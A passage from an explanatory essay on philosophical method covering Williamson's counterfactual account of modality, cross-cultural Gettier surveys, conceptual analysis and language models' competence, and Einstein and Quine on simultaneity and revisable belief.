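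Write □A for "A is necessary", ¬A for "A is false", and ⊥ for a contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining". He starts from two principles:

- If A could not have been true without B being true, then B would have been true if A had been: □(A → B) → (A □→ B).
- If B would have been true if A had been, and A is possible, then B is possible: (A □→ B) → (◇A → ◇B).

Suppose first that A is necessary. Then A is false in no possible situation, so, trivially, every possible situation in which A is false contains a contradiction: □(¬A → ⊥). By the first principle, if A had been false, a contradiction would have been true: ¬A □→ ⊥.

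Now suppose instead that ¬A □→ ⊥. By the second principle, if ¬A were possible, a contradiction would be possible too. No contradiction is possible, so ¬A is impossible, and A is necessary. Putting the two halves together:

□A ↔ (¬A □→ ⊥)

Something is possible just when its negation is not necessary. So if we put ¬A in place of A and deny both sides, we get:

◇A ↔ ¬(A □→ ⊥)

A is necessary just when a contradiction would follow if A were false, and possible just when no contradiction would follow if A were true. This gives a fallible test of whether something is possible. If you imagine Henry VIII marrying a seventh time, you reach no contradiction however long you continue, which suggests that he could have. But if you suppose that three plus three is seven and subtract six from both sides, you get the contradiction 0 = 1.

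Williamson argues that ordinary people do get practice with suppositions that lead to contradictions, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will. An example is the supposition that a barber in the next village shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. It sounds harmless, but it implies that the barber shaves himself if and only if he does not. So anyone who can develop suppositions will sometimes run into contradictions, and needs no further capacity to recognise impossibilities.

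### Experience and evolution

Williamson thinks this account makes the distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge (the kind that relies on experience as evidence) much less useful. Imagine someone who has learned to judge distances by eye in inches and, separately, in centimetres, but has never learned to convert between them. Looking at two marks close together, she judges that if the gap between them had been nine inches or more, it would also have measured no less than nineteen centimetres. She is right, since nine inches is nearly 23 centimetres. She isn't recalling any measurements, so experience is not her evidence. But she has learned more from experience than what the words mean, because someone could understand both words and still judge distances badly.

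Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, adds examples that differ only in degree. It is clearly a posteriori that anyone who looked out of Williamson's bedroom window would see a tree, but it seems much closer to a priori that anyone who looked around in the middle of a forest would see one. How easily someone in an armchair can tell whether you would see a tree *n* metres away depends on *n*.

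He thinks the same may hold for philosophical claims, such as "whoever knows something believes it". Some philosophers who speak good English deny this claim. Perhaps they learned to tell knowledge from ignorance through a slightly different series of examples, and the difference was just enough to change their judgement. That is plausible, but while a person who judges distances badly can find out with a ruler, two philosophers who disagree because their experiences have trained them differently have no similar way to check which of them had the better training.

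Evolution gives us another reason to doubt that there is a separate philosophical faculty. Williamson argues that extra mental machinery uses resources, and that machinery that helped only with philosophy would hardly have been useful enough to justify them. Thinking about conditionals is useful enough, because anyone choosing between two options has to consider how each would turn out. This is a good argument against a faculty that only philosophers use, but a weaker one against BonJour, who thinks that everyone needs rational insight to draw conclusions about what they haven't observed. It also doesn't show that an ability that evolved for choosing between options will be equally good at deciding what counts as knowledge.

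### The person who knew about the clock

Ichikawa and Jarvis object that line 2 of the argument could too easily be false, and Anna-Sara Malmgren has raised the same problem. In another story of Gettier's type, someone looks at a clock at 8:28 and believes from its reading that it is 8:28, but the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time. But suppose a real person once fitted this description and was aware all along that the clock had stopped exactly 24 hours before. That person did know the time, so it isn't true that anyone in the situation described would lack knowledge, and line 2 is false. It would follow that a student who had never heard of this person rejected the definition because of an unsound argument, which is hard to believe.

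Williamson offers two replies in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). Sometimes the conversation limits which people are relevant, so that someone on a distant planet, for example, would not count. Otherwise the student did make a mistake, and should repair the story by adding that the person has no idea that the clock has stopped. Williamson thinks people are reluctant to admit small errors like this. If someone mistakes another man for Dave and says that Dave isn't wearing a tie when he is, the statement is false, even though the other man in the room has no tie.

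The second reply is not very convincing. The student would repair her story in the same way if someone merely pointed out that a person *could* know about the clock, and that possibility alone does not make line 2 false. So her willingness to add a detail is not evidence that she was wrong before. It is also unclear how she could know line 2 even when it is true, since she can't check whether anyone in the world has looked at a stopped clock in the wrong way.

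Ichikawa and Jarvis suggest treating the story as fiction. Readers of a novel assume that the heroine has two ears even if no sentence mentions them, and readers of the clock story assume that the person trusts the clock. If *g* is the filled-in story, the argument is that *g* is possible and that, necessarily, if *g* is true then someone has a justified true belief without knowledge: □(g → N). Real people who fit the original words no longer affect the argument. Williamson objects that each reader would have a private argument about their own version of the story. The answer is that readers share conventions for filling in stories, and can add details when they find that they have understood one differently.

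This is a better account of what Gettier's readers do, and it doesn't threaten anti-exceptionalism about capacities, since filling in a story is as ordinary as wondering about a rock. But the new premise is about what must be so, not just what would be so, and Bealer would say that we need a rational intuition to know it. Williamson can reply that his equivalences turn claims about necessity back into counterfactuals, but he then depends more heavily on those equivalences.

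### What to hold fixed

Williamson agrees with the philosopher Saul Kripke that gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, because anything with a different number would have been a different substance. So if we suppose that gold is not the element with atomic number 79, we should reach a contradiction, but we do so only if we keep gold's atomic number fixed while we change other things. Someone who knew no chemistry would find no contradiction and might wrongly conclude that the number could have been 80.

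Sonia Roca-Royes and other critics therefore object that the method presupposes knowledge of what is constitutive, meaning what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Traditional accounts held that we learn what is possible by seeing what we can conceive, but people seem able to conceive of water without oxygen, which is impossible. The counterfactual method appears to have the same problem, since people who don't know what water is made of can suppose that it contains no oxygen and never reach a contradiction.

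Williamson replies that holding facts like gold's atomic number fixed is part of how we develop suppositions in general, and that we judge them necessary only as a result. That may well be right about gold, but it helps less with questions that philosophers dispute, such as whether pain is identical to some state of the brain. People who already believe that it is will hold the identity fixed and find a contradiction in denying it, while people who don't will find none, so the result only reflects what they already thought. An ability to always tell whether a supposition leads to a contradiction, even on such questions, would be as remarkable as the rational intuition that Williamson wants to do without.

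Anti-exceptionalists could instead begin with the everyday word "can". People know that a cup can break and that they can reach a shelf. These are possibilities within limits, such as the height of the shelf and the length of their arms, but whatever is possible within limits is also possible in the widest sense. Relaxing the limits then leads to more remote possibilities, without the need to evaluate a conditional about something impossible. Williamson points out that if there could easily have been a huge explosion after a fire in an explosives factory, then an explosion was possible in the widest sense. But if the factory's precautions ruled one out, it doesn't follow that an explosion was impossible in that sense. So this approach is better at establishing that things are possible than that they are impossible. That is enough for Gettier's argument, which needs only one possible case,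 and the PowerPoint lecture was an actual one.

### Asking people in 24 places

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most of the students they tested from East Asian and South Asian backgrounds did not share the usual verdict on a Gettier case. If that result holds, philosophers might have mistaken a local habit for a fact about knowledge. But each of those two groups had only 23 people, and everyone answered in English.

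Stich later joined a team that questioned people in their native languages instead. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues collected answers from 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. They analysed 245, leaving out, among others, those who thought the beliefs in the stories were unjustified. Participants read two Gettier cases, plus a clear case of knowledge and a case of false belief. For each, they first said whether the person knew, and later chose between saying she knew and saying she only felt as if she knew. On the second question, between 64.9% and 94.6% denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, depending on the country and the story. On the first, only about a third of the Bengali speakers did. The researchers suspect this is because the Bengali word for knowing can also mean something closer to believing.

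Machery, Stich and colleagues ran a larger follow-up, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, with 2,838 participants at 24 sites and in 17 languages, and analysed the responses of 2,230 of them. Participants read a story in which Paul's wife Mary is late home, so he phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. The researchers asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. When participants could answer that he thought he knew but did not actually know, a majority denied knowledge at 23 of the 24 sites, usually about 70% to 90%. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much.

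Answers to the plain question were again more mixed. At around half the sites there was no clear majority either way, and in some countries, such as France and Italy, most people said that Paul knew. People sometimes use "know" to mean "feel sure", and the second question removes that ambiguity. But it may also have led some participants towards the philosophers' answer by stating it. This is less of a concern for the earlier study, because far fewer people chose that answer in the clear case of knowledge. The larger study included no such comparison.

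Machery and colleagues found no difference between men and women, but they did find one related to reflection. Participants took a test of three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Those who solved all three had two to three times the odds of denying that Paul knew, compared with those who solved none. Conscientious people were less likely to deny it, for no obvious reason. People who agree about Paul's case may still disagree about others. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, reports that people attribute knowledge to someone less often when that person's evidence is only apparent than when it is authentic, but some of the results differed between the United States and India.

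The surveys make it unlikely that Gettier's verdict is peculiar to English-speaking philosophers, which fits the view that it comes from an ordinary capacity. They don't show that the verdict is true, because, as Williamson points out, an innate human bias could lead everyone to the same false conclusion.

### Useful shortcuts that sometimes fail

Williamson has come to think that shared errors of this kind cause many philosophical problems. An objection to his own account of necessity led him to this view. The equivalences hold only if every counterfactual about an impossible situation is true. So "If there were a largest prime, it would make no difference to mathematics" has to be true, because there couldn't be a largest prime. Many able philosophers told him that this was obviously false.

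His first response was that such examples fail when we think them through. Suppose someone is asked for 5 + 7, answers "11", and later says, "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right." This seems false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. So if he gave 0 right answers, he would also have given 1.

Williamson still had to explain why the examples are so convincing. He suggests that we rely on a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Once we accept "If A were so, C would be so", we automatically reject "If A were so, C would not be so". This works well when A is possible but fails when A is impossible. Mathematicians regularly accept both conditionals when they refute a hypothesis by deriving a contradiction from it.

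In *Suppose and Tell* (2020), Williamson treats this as part of a more general heuristic for assessing "if A, then C": suppose A, and take the attitude to the conditional that you then take to C. If you would be 80% confident of C supposing A, you become 80% confident of the conditional. David Lewis rejected this orthodox view about probability. Williamson thinks people do assess conditionals this way, but he takes results like Lewis's to show that the method is inconsistent, so no account of what "if" means could make all their verdicts true.

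Williamson now suspects that philosophical paradoxes in general arise from useful heuristics, as visual illusions arise from shortcuts in the visual system. For example, people ignore small differences because they can't reconsider every classification whenever something changes slightly, and this habit would also explain the puzzle about the heap of beans. *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) gives a related warning about overfitting. Scientists know that a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit all the data, including the mistakes in it, and that such theories predict badly. Williamson thinks philosophers do something similar when they keep complicating a theory to fit every verdict about a case.

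This approach risks letting anyone dismiss an awkward counterexample as the product of a heuristic. Williamson's own theory of "if" implies that "If my lottery ticket won, it lost" is true whenever the ticket didn't win, and he blames a heuristic for our tendency to reject such sentences. A defender of the old definition of knowledge could likewise say that a heuristic misleads us about Smith and his coins. To justify this, the defender would have to identify the heuristic and show that it leads to trouble elsewhere, as Williamson tries to do for conditionals. Until someone does, the verdict on Smith looks fairly secure. It holds up in quite different stories and in a real lecture hall, and people who are good at resisting tempting answers accept it more often.

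If Williamson is right about heuristics, a person could be excellent at everyday conditionals and still make the same mistakes as philosophers. The heuristic almost never fails in everyday life, so years of practice would give her little reason to distrust it. A survey wouldn't reveal the problem either if everyone used the same heuristic. Williamson found the problem by comparing verdicts with one another and with a simple logical theory, which people rarely have reason to do when they wonder where a rock would have landed.

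## Vixens and female foxes: analysis as mastery of language

Anyone who knows what the words mean can apparently see that every vixen is a female fox, without examining foxes, using rational intuition, or imagining what would have happened in other circumstances. According to exceptionalism about concepts, philosophy as a whole works this way, so a philosopher needs only linguistic competence.

### Truth by definition

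Philosophers call sentences like "every vixen is a female fox" analytic. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, and A. J. Ayer, who popularised its ideas in Britain, hoped that analytic sentences would solve an old problem for empiricists. If all knowledge of the world comes through the senses, it is hard to say how we know that 2 + 2 = 4, since we would not let any observation count against it. John Stuart Mill had treated arithmetic as a very well confirmed generalisation, but few people found this believable. Carnap and Ayer held instead that logic and mathematics follow from our rules for using symbols and tell us nothing about the world. They can still surprise us, Ayer explains in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), because our minds are limited. Hardly anyone can see at a glance that 91 × 79 = 7,189. On this view, philosophers would likewise work on language, defining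 words such as "cause", while scientists would find out the facts.

"Vixen" means the same as "female fox", so we can replace the second "vixen" in "every vixen is a vixen" to get "every vixen is a female fox". But this assumes we already know that every vixen is a vixen, and a definition of "vixen" does not explain how we know that.

In *Postscript*, Boghossian separates two ideas that earlier writers had conflated. A sentence is metaphysically analytic if its meaning alone makes it true. Boghossian rejects this idea. A sentence is epistemically analytic if understanding it is enough to justify believing it. If everything we know a priori were epistemically analytic, a special faculty would be unnecessary.

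Boghossian once defended epistemic analyticity as an account of logic and conceptual truths, but now thinks it cannot cover everything. He agrees with BonJour about red and green, and adds that having both concepts is just having each one. He thinks that if we can't learn from either concept alone that the colours exclude each other, we can't learn it from the pair. This last step is too quick, because someone who knows each of two keys may still have to hold them side by side to learn that they differ. But then comparing the concepts takes further thinking, and the defender of epistemic analyticity has to explain what that involves.

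### Judging cases without a definition

Words like "knowledge" are harder to analyze than "vixen" because nobody has found a definition that works. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson defended a kind of conceptual analysis that does not depend on finding one. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), Chalmers and Jackson use Gettier's story about the Ford and Barcelona as their model. Readers could tell from the description that Smith did not know, although four decades of attempts had not produced a generally accepted definition of knowledge. Philosophers test definitions against such verdicts, so the verdicts cannot depend on the definitions. A speaker's competence with a word is the ability to say what it applies to in a situation, once she has heard enough about the situation.

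Their other main example is water. Suppose someone tells you that the clear liquid that falls as rain, fills the lakes and comes out of taps consists of H₂O molecules. You conclude that water is H₂O. If she had told you instead that all this liquid consists of some other chemical, XYZ, you would have concluded that water is XYZ. You can make both judgements before you know which description is true, and you don't need a definition of "water" for either. Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, but competent speakers could have worked out in advance what the chemists would need to find.

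Chalmers and Jackson call these judgements application conditionals. They have the form E → C, where E describes a situation without using the word in question and C states what the word applies to. Some of these conditionals are not a priori. For example, "If the glass contains H₂O, it contains water" depends on chemistry. But we can add the missing chemistry, F, to get (E and F) → C. They argue that once the description includes every relevant fact, there is no further evidence to gain from experience, so the conditional is a priori.

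This is compatible with Kripke's argument that water could not have been anything other than H₂O. The XYZ conditional is about what to conclude if our own world turns out that way, while Kripke's claim is about what could have been so, given that our world did not turn out that way. Kripke also relies on judgements of the first kind. He asks us to suppose that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that his friend Gödel stole the proof. We would still use "Gödel" for the thief, so the name does not just mean "whoever proved incompleteness".

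Chalmers and Jackson think that a complete description of the world would settle every ordinary truth about things like water and living beings. This description would contain all the truths of physics, all the truths about conscious experience, a statement that there is nothing else, and a "you are here" marker. Chalmers develops the idea most fully in *Constructing the World* (2012), where he extends it to nearly all truths and imagines a "Cosmoscope", a device that holds the description and lets its user zoom in on any part.

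However, people who use the same word correctly may not share the same application conditionals. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, so he could know without further observation that Neptune, if it existed, disturbed Uranus. If his wife knew only that Neptune was the thing he was looking for, she would have needed information about him to work out what the name applied to. Chalmers and Jackson set such cases aside by considering only speakers who do not defer to others, but most people defer to experts about many words. Nimtz (2004) also thinks that the XYZ case gives their theory less support than it seems to, and denies that we can do the metaphysics of nature by analysing our concepts of natural kinds.

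The theory also assumes that the speaker reasons well. This assumption matters little for the word "water", since almost anyone can match a description of rain and lakes to it. But competent speakers may need years of argument to decide, for example, whether a patient in a permanent coma is still a person. If so, linguistic competence is only the starting point, and the rest of what they need may well be the ordinary reasoning that anti-exceptionalists have in mind.

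### Peter and Stephen

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, Williamson attacks the idea that analysis is mastery of language using its safest example, the sentence "every vixen is a vixen". He imagines two native English speakers who understand the sentence but reject it.

Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes, because he read it on the internet, that foxes have never existed and that British intelligence planted the evidence for them. He concludes that there are no vixens and that "every vixen is a vixen" is false.

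Stephen believes in foxes but has a theory about vague words on which a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false. He gives such a sentence the value ½, where 1 is true and 0 is false. On his theory, the value of "if A, then B" is either 1 minus the value of A or the value of B, whichever is higher. Some distant ancestor of foxes was a borderline case of a vixen. For that animal, "if it is a vixen, it is a vixen" gets the higher of 1 − ½ and ½, which is ½. "Every vixen is a vixen" can't be truer than its least true instance, so Stephen does not accept it as true.

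Williamson thinks both men are wrong, but that a language lesson would not help them. They talk about foxes and use "every" as fluently as anyone, and their friends might not notice anything odd for years. They also mean the same as the rest of us by "every". If Peter meant something different, his theory would describe only his own word and would not conflict with anyone else's. If people can understand even this sentence without accepting it, then understanding a sentence never guarantees accepting it.

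In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) answers that understanding requires something weaker than assent. A person must find certain inferences "primitively compelling", meaning compelling when she considers them apart from her other beliefs. For example, part of understanding "and" is finding the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" compelling in this way. Boghossian imagines Vanna, an expert who decides that this form of inference fails in quantum mechanics. She stops accepting it, but she can still find it primitively compelling, just as a handcuffed man can still be disposed to hit someone.

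Williamson replies that Vanna's disposition might fade over the years, like any other habit. Boghossian distinguishes two ways this could happen. In the first, the inference no longer persuades her all things considered, but she may still find it compelling in itself. In the second, she finds it completely implausible and thinks people accept it only because of indoctrination, and it is then no longer clear that she means what we mean by "and". Boghossian suggests that we set aside Vanna's expertise, which may be the only reason we trust her understanding, and ask whether a child learning "and" could master the word without ever seeing any reason to think that Mary ate the apple.

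It is hard to believe that she could, so Boghossian seems to be right about "and". His test also handles Stephen's case, since nobody without a theory of vagueness would share Stephen's doubts. Peter's case is harder. People who have never studied logic may well hesitate over "every unicorn is a unicorn", knowing there are no unicorns, and it would be strange to conclude that they don't understand "every". Boghossian could switch to "if anything is a vixen, it is a vixen", but then he has to choose his examples carefully even in elementary logic.

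Paolo Casalegno offers a different counterexample, a woman who cannot make inferences but correctly describes what she sees with sentences such as "the box is red and the book is blue". Boghossian replies that she has not fully mastered "and", and that a similar case for "if" is hard to imagine.

Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, thinks the two sides never needed this argument. To grasp a concept is to know how to use it properly, and a person can know how to use a concept without being disposed to use it. People who refuse to use the slur "Boche" for Germans, for example, still know how others use it. Wright adds that speakers should by default use words in the standard way, so they are not being irresponsible when they make the inferences a concept requires. He accepts that inferring responsibly is not the same as having evidence for the conclusion.

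The slur shows why the difference matters, since people who used it readily inferred "he is cruel" from "he is German", and mastering the word did not make that a good inference. Boghossian himself no longer holds that such dispositions justify beliefs merely by being part of understanding, mostly because people can't tell by introspection which of their dispositions are part of it. Even if he is right about "and", understanding ensures agreement only on sentences philosophers rarely dispute, not on ones like "whoever knows something believes it".

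Trobok says in *Defending Analyticity* that Williamson's view cannot properly explain how we know that vixens are female foxes. Williamson could say that we know it as we know many general truths, by using skills learned from experience, but this is less tidy than an answer that mentions only the meaning of "vixen".

### Language models as competent speakers

A language model learns words from their use. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its replies. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model trained this way may be able to do more than predict text, since the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe it. They also warn that a model may pass a test by using a shortcut, or fail it for reasons unrelated to the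 ability being tested.

The evidence that models have mastered grammar is strong. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent speaker continues with "are", although the nearest noun is singular, and modern models also give "are" a higher probability than "is". Models trained only on text with subjects next to their verbs still handled sentences with many words between the two. When other researchers erased a model's internal information about singular and plural, it got worse at choosing the verb, so it must have been using that information.

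If analysis takes only linguistic competence, a system that has mastered meaning as well as a competent speaker should be good at it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, all old by now, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it was then asked to classify possible examples, produce its own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models got about 27% of the classifications wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and failed about 40% of the time at each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

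Most people have the opposite problem. Cephalus could no doubt recognise many just acts, but he couldn't define justice. A model can learn a definition from the many textbooks that print it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. If a model can go wrong in stranger ways, we learn less about it from the same questions. The contrast is probably not quite so sharp, since students also recite definitions they can't apply.

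Another study, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), found that models could miss small changes in a case. The moral ratings of four older models closely matched people's ratings of 30 well-known scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words, for example replacing stray cats with rats in a scenario about setting traps. People thought it unethical to trap the cats but ethical to trap the rats. After such changes, the models' ratings matched people's much less closely. This would be a serious weakness in philosophy, where an example often depends on a small change. For instance, it is fine to return a friend's weapons, but not if he has gone mad.

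Philosophers also need to distinguish claims that are merely false, such as "foxes lay eggs", from claims that are impossible, such as "some vixens are male". *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that the two correspond to different patterns of activity inside a small model. The study used only 17 families of examples, and it shows that the model contains information about this distinction but does not show that the model uses it.

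*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) is the most direct test of analysis. It started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a friend is a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, did both jobs for ten rounds. In another, three models from different companies took turns at random for fifty rounds.

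Some of the counterexamples were good. Against "a game is an activity done for fun", Opus described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and everyone agreed that he is still playing a game. Others were poor, such as using a farm two miles from the next one to refute the claim that neighbours have to live close to each other, since two miles can be close in the countryside.

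Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had produced. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus and an individual rater disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. Agreement between Opus and each person ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, and agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So Opus was about as good as another person at picking out the better counterexamples, but it was far more lenient. Its lenient judgments weren't always clearly wrong. Opus counted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game, and four of the five people did not, but English speakers do talk about games of make-believe.

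Even by Opus's lenient standard, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 69% in the first round to between 17% and 30% in the last five. When the three models took turns, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus rated them slightly more accurate after two rounds, but its ratings didn't improve after that. The models often repaired a definition by adding another exception instead of finding what the exceptions had in common.

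Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to play the same game, and philosophers might also do badly if they had to repair a definition fifty times in a row. Philosophers' definitions of knowledge also got longer after Gettier. But a good philosopher would presumably notice when she had run out of real counterexamples, while the models kept repairing definitions in response to bad ones. Either the models had not fully mastered words like "neighbour", or analysis takes some judgement beyond mastery of the words. The first explanation fits the farm example and the second fits the lists of exceptions, so both are probably partly right.

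### Philosophy as clarification

Wittgenstein thought, both early and late in his life, that philosophers should clear up confusions about language instead of building theories. William James gives a good example. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James's friends argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James resolved the disagreement by distinguishing two meanings of "go round". The man goes round the squirrel if this means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it.

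On this conception of philosophy, language models may already be close to the best human philosophers. People use them every day to find ambiguities and clarify writing. Developers' existing training improves this skill, and they have strong commercial reasons to continue it. On this view, models would help individuals think more clearly without having to produce a theory of justice.

This is plausible for many everyday confusions, but a good clarifier also has to leave clear language alone. If Opus accepts nearly twice as many counterexamples as people do, it will sometimes find fault with definitions that were fine. A model could also have learned James's famous squirrel example from books, so a fair test would use disputes that nobody has written about.

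Another doubt is that a model has only dealt with words, whereas people learned "water" partly by drinking it. Wittgenstein, too, tied the use of a word to activities such as fetching building stones. But judging a described case means going from a description to a verdict, and both are in words. A model might also refer to water through the people who wrote its training text, much as Le Verrier's wife could refer to Neptune through her husband. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the relations among colour words in models trained only on text match those among colours in human perception. Still, Chalmers and Jackson include truths about experience in their complete description because people may need them to know what is red or hot. A model could have trouble with new cases where the verdict depends on what something feels like.

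Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, poses a puzzle about rules. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past use does not settle which rule she was following. A model's training text is also finite, so it fits more than one rule. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses experiments with invented languages to argue that models follow rules by means of patterns more abstract than which words occur together. But models can also fail to keep following a rule that someone has just stated. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1, an older model, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. They told it to start by assuming the answer was yes,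 read from left to right, and change its answer if it found a counterexample. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer.

People also lose their place in long lists. Neither Wittgenstein nor Chalmers and Jackson would expect a competent speaker to be able to state the rule for a word. Wittgenstein used "game" as an example of a word whose uses share no single feature but resemble one another like members of a family. He would probably have blamed the 95-word definitions on the request for a definition. Applying a word inconsistently from one case to the next is more serious, because someone who does this while trying to remove a confusion may be creating it.

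Clarification may also not give people all they want from philosophy. Boghossian points out that if someone uses "good" to mean whatever produces the most happiness, we can still ask whether her concept of good is the correct one. Nobody asks this about the concept of a square as four-sided. A model could help her see exactly what she means by "good" and what that commits her to, but she might still wonder whether she ought to live by it.

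## Einstein on simultaneity: philosophy as part of science

People can ask whether they have the right concept in physics as well as in ethics. In 1905 nearly all physicists would have said that two events either happen at the same time or don't, regardless of who observes them. Albert Einstein asked what "simultaneous" means when the events are far apart, and his answer became part of the special theory of relativity. His work on simultaneity is a good example for naturalism about method, the view that philosophy is continuous with science and should be judged by the same evidence.

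### Two clocks and a ray of light

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, points out that when someone says a train arrives at 7 o'clock, she means that its arrival is simultaneous with her watch pointing to 7. So she might define the time of an event as the position of the hand on her watch. This works for events next to the watch. For a distant event, she would have to know where the hand was when the event happened, which is what the definition was supposed to tell her. She could go by the moment when light from the event reaches her, but then the time of the event would depend on where she stood.

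Einstein instead imagines identical clocks at two places, A and B. This gives him an "A time" and a "B time", but no time common to both. He then stipulates that light takes as long to travel from A to B as from B to A. Suppose light leaves A when the clock there reads t₁, bounces off a mirror at B when the clock there reads t₂, and gets back to A when the clock there reads t₃. The clocks agree, by definition, if

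t₂ − t₁ = t₃ − t₂

If light leaves A at 12:00 and returns from B at 12:10, the clock at B should have read 12:05 when the light arrived. Two distant events are simultaneous if clocks synchronized this way, one beside each event, show the same time when the events happen.

Einstein then considers a rod moving lengthwise at speed *v*, with a clock at each end that always shows the same time as the stationary clocks it passes. Let *c* be the speed of light and *r* the length of the rod as stationary observers measure it. Light sent forwards has to catch up with the front of the rod, which takes *r*/(*c* − *v*). On the way back, the rear of the rod moves towards the light, so the return takes *r*/(*c* + *v*). If the rod moves at half the speed of light and *r* is the distance light travels in three seconds, these times are 6 seconds and 2 seconds. The clocks therefore read 0 when the light leaves,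 6 when it reaches the front and 8 when it returns. People travelling with the rod who apply Einstein's definition expect a middle reading of 4, so they conclude that their clocks disagree, while stationary observers conclude that the clocks agree. So events that are simultaneous for one group are not simultaneous for the other.

To reach this result, Einstein needed two postulates as well as the definition: the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and the speed of light doesn't depend on the motion of its source. Without them, a physicist who believed in absolute rest could have replied that the travellers were misapplying the definition, because they were moving and light really was slower relative to them in one direction. Einstein had evidence for the first postulate. Moving a magnet past a wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet, and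 nobody had managed to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that was supposed to carry light.

The work on the definition is conceptual analysis, much like Socrates' conversation about justice. Einstein later credited David Hume and the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach with helping him to see the problem. But he didn't treat the judgments of competent speakers as final. They would have said that simultaneity has nothing to do with motion, and he concluded that they were wrong. Chalmers and Jackson could reply that a competent speaker who knew all the physics would agree with Einstein. Perhaps she would, but her agreement would depend on much more than mastery of the word.

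Einstein's work differs most clearly from philosophy in that physicists could test his theory's prediction that moving clocks run slow by a definite amount. But they could not test every part of the theory. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that nobody can measure how long light takes to travel in one direction without already having clocks that agree. So someone could set the clock at B to 12:03 instead of 12:05 and adjust the rest of physics to match. Philosophers still disagree about whether Einstein's way of setting the clocks was only a convention.

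### Beliefs that face experience together

W. V. Quine thought that nobody could draw the kind of line that would make Einstein's definition philosophy and his postulates physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argues that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. To predict anything, a physicist needs a theory, some mathematics and logic, and assumptions about her instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Hendrik Lorentz, for example, explained the failure to detect the Earth's motion by supposing that moving bodies contract, and he kept absolute simultaneity. According to Quine, people can keep any belief if they change enough others, and they might have reason to give up any belief, even a law of logic. Some physicists had proposed dropping the principle that every statement is either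 true or false in order to simplify quantum mechanics.

If Quine is right, no truths depend on meaning alone, so philosophers can't claim such truths as their own subject. He doesn't know whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and he blames the word "analytic", since he understands "green" and "extended". He thinks beliefs differ only in how readily we would revise them. An unexpected experience could easily make us doubt that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but it would take much more to make us doubt that there are sets. In his view, questions about what exists are on a par with questions in natural science.

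H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied that someone who stops accepting "every vixen is female" may simply have started to use "vixen" differently. If so, the fact that people can give up any sentence doesn't show that no sentence is true by definition. This reply is convincing about vixens but less so about simultaneity, because Einstein's opponents took him to be disagreeing with them, not using the word differently. Quine also needs standards for choosing between revisions. He mentions simplicity and a preference for small changes, which leaves him open to Bealer's charge that empiricists rely on standards they can't justify.

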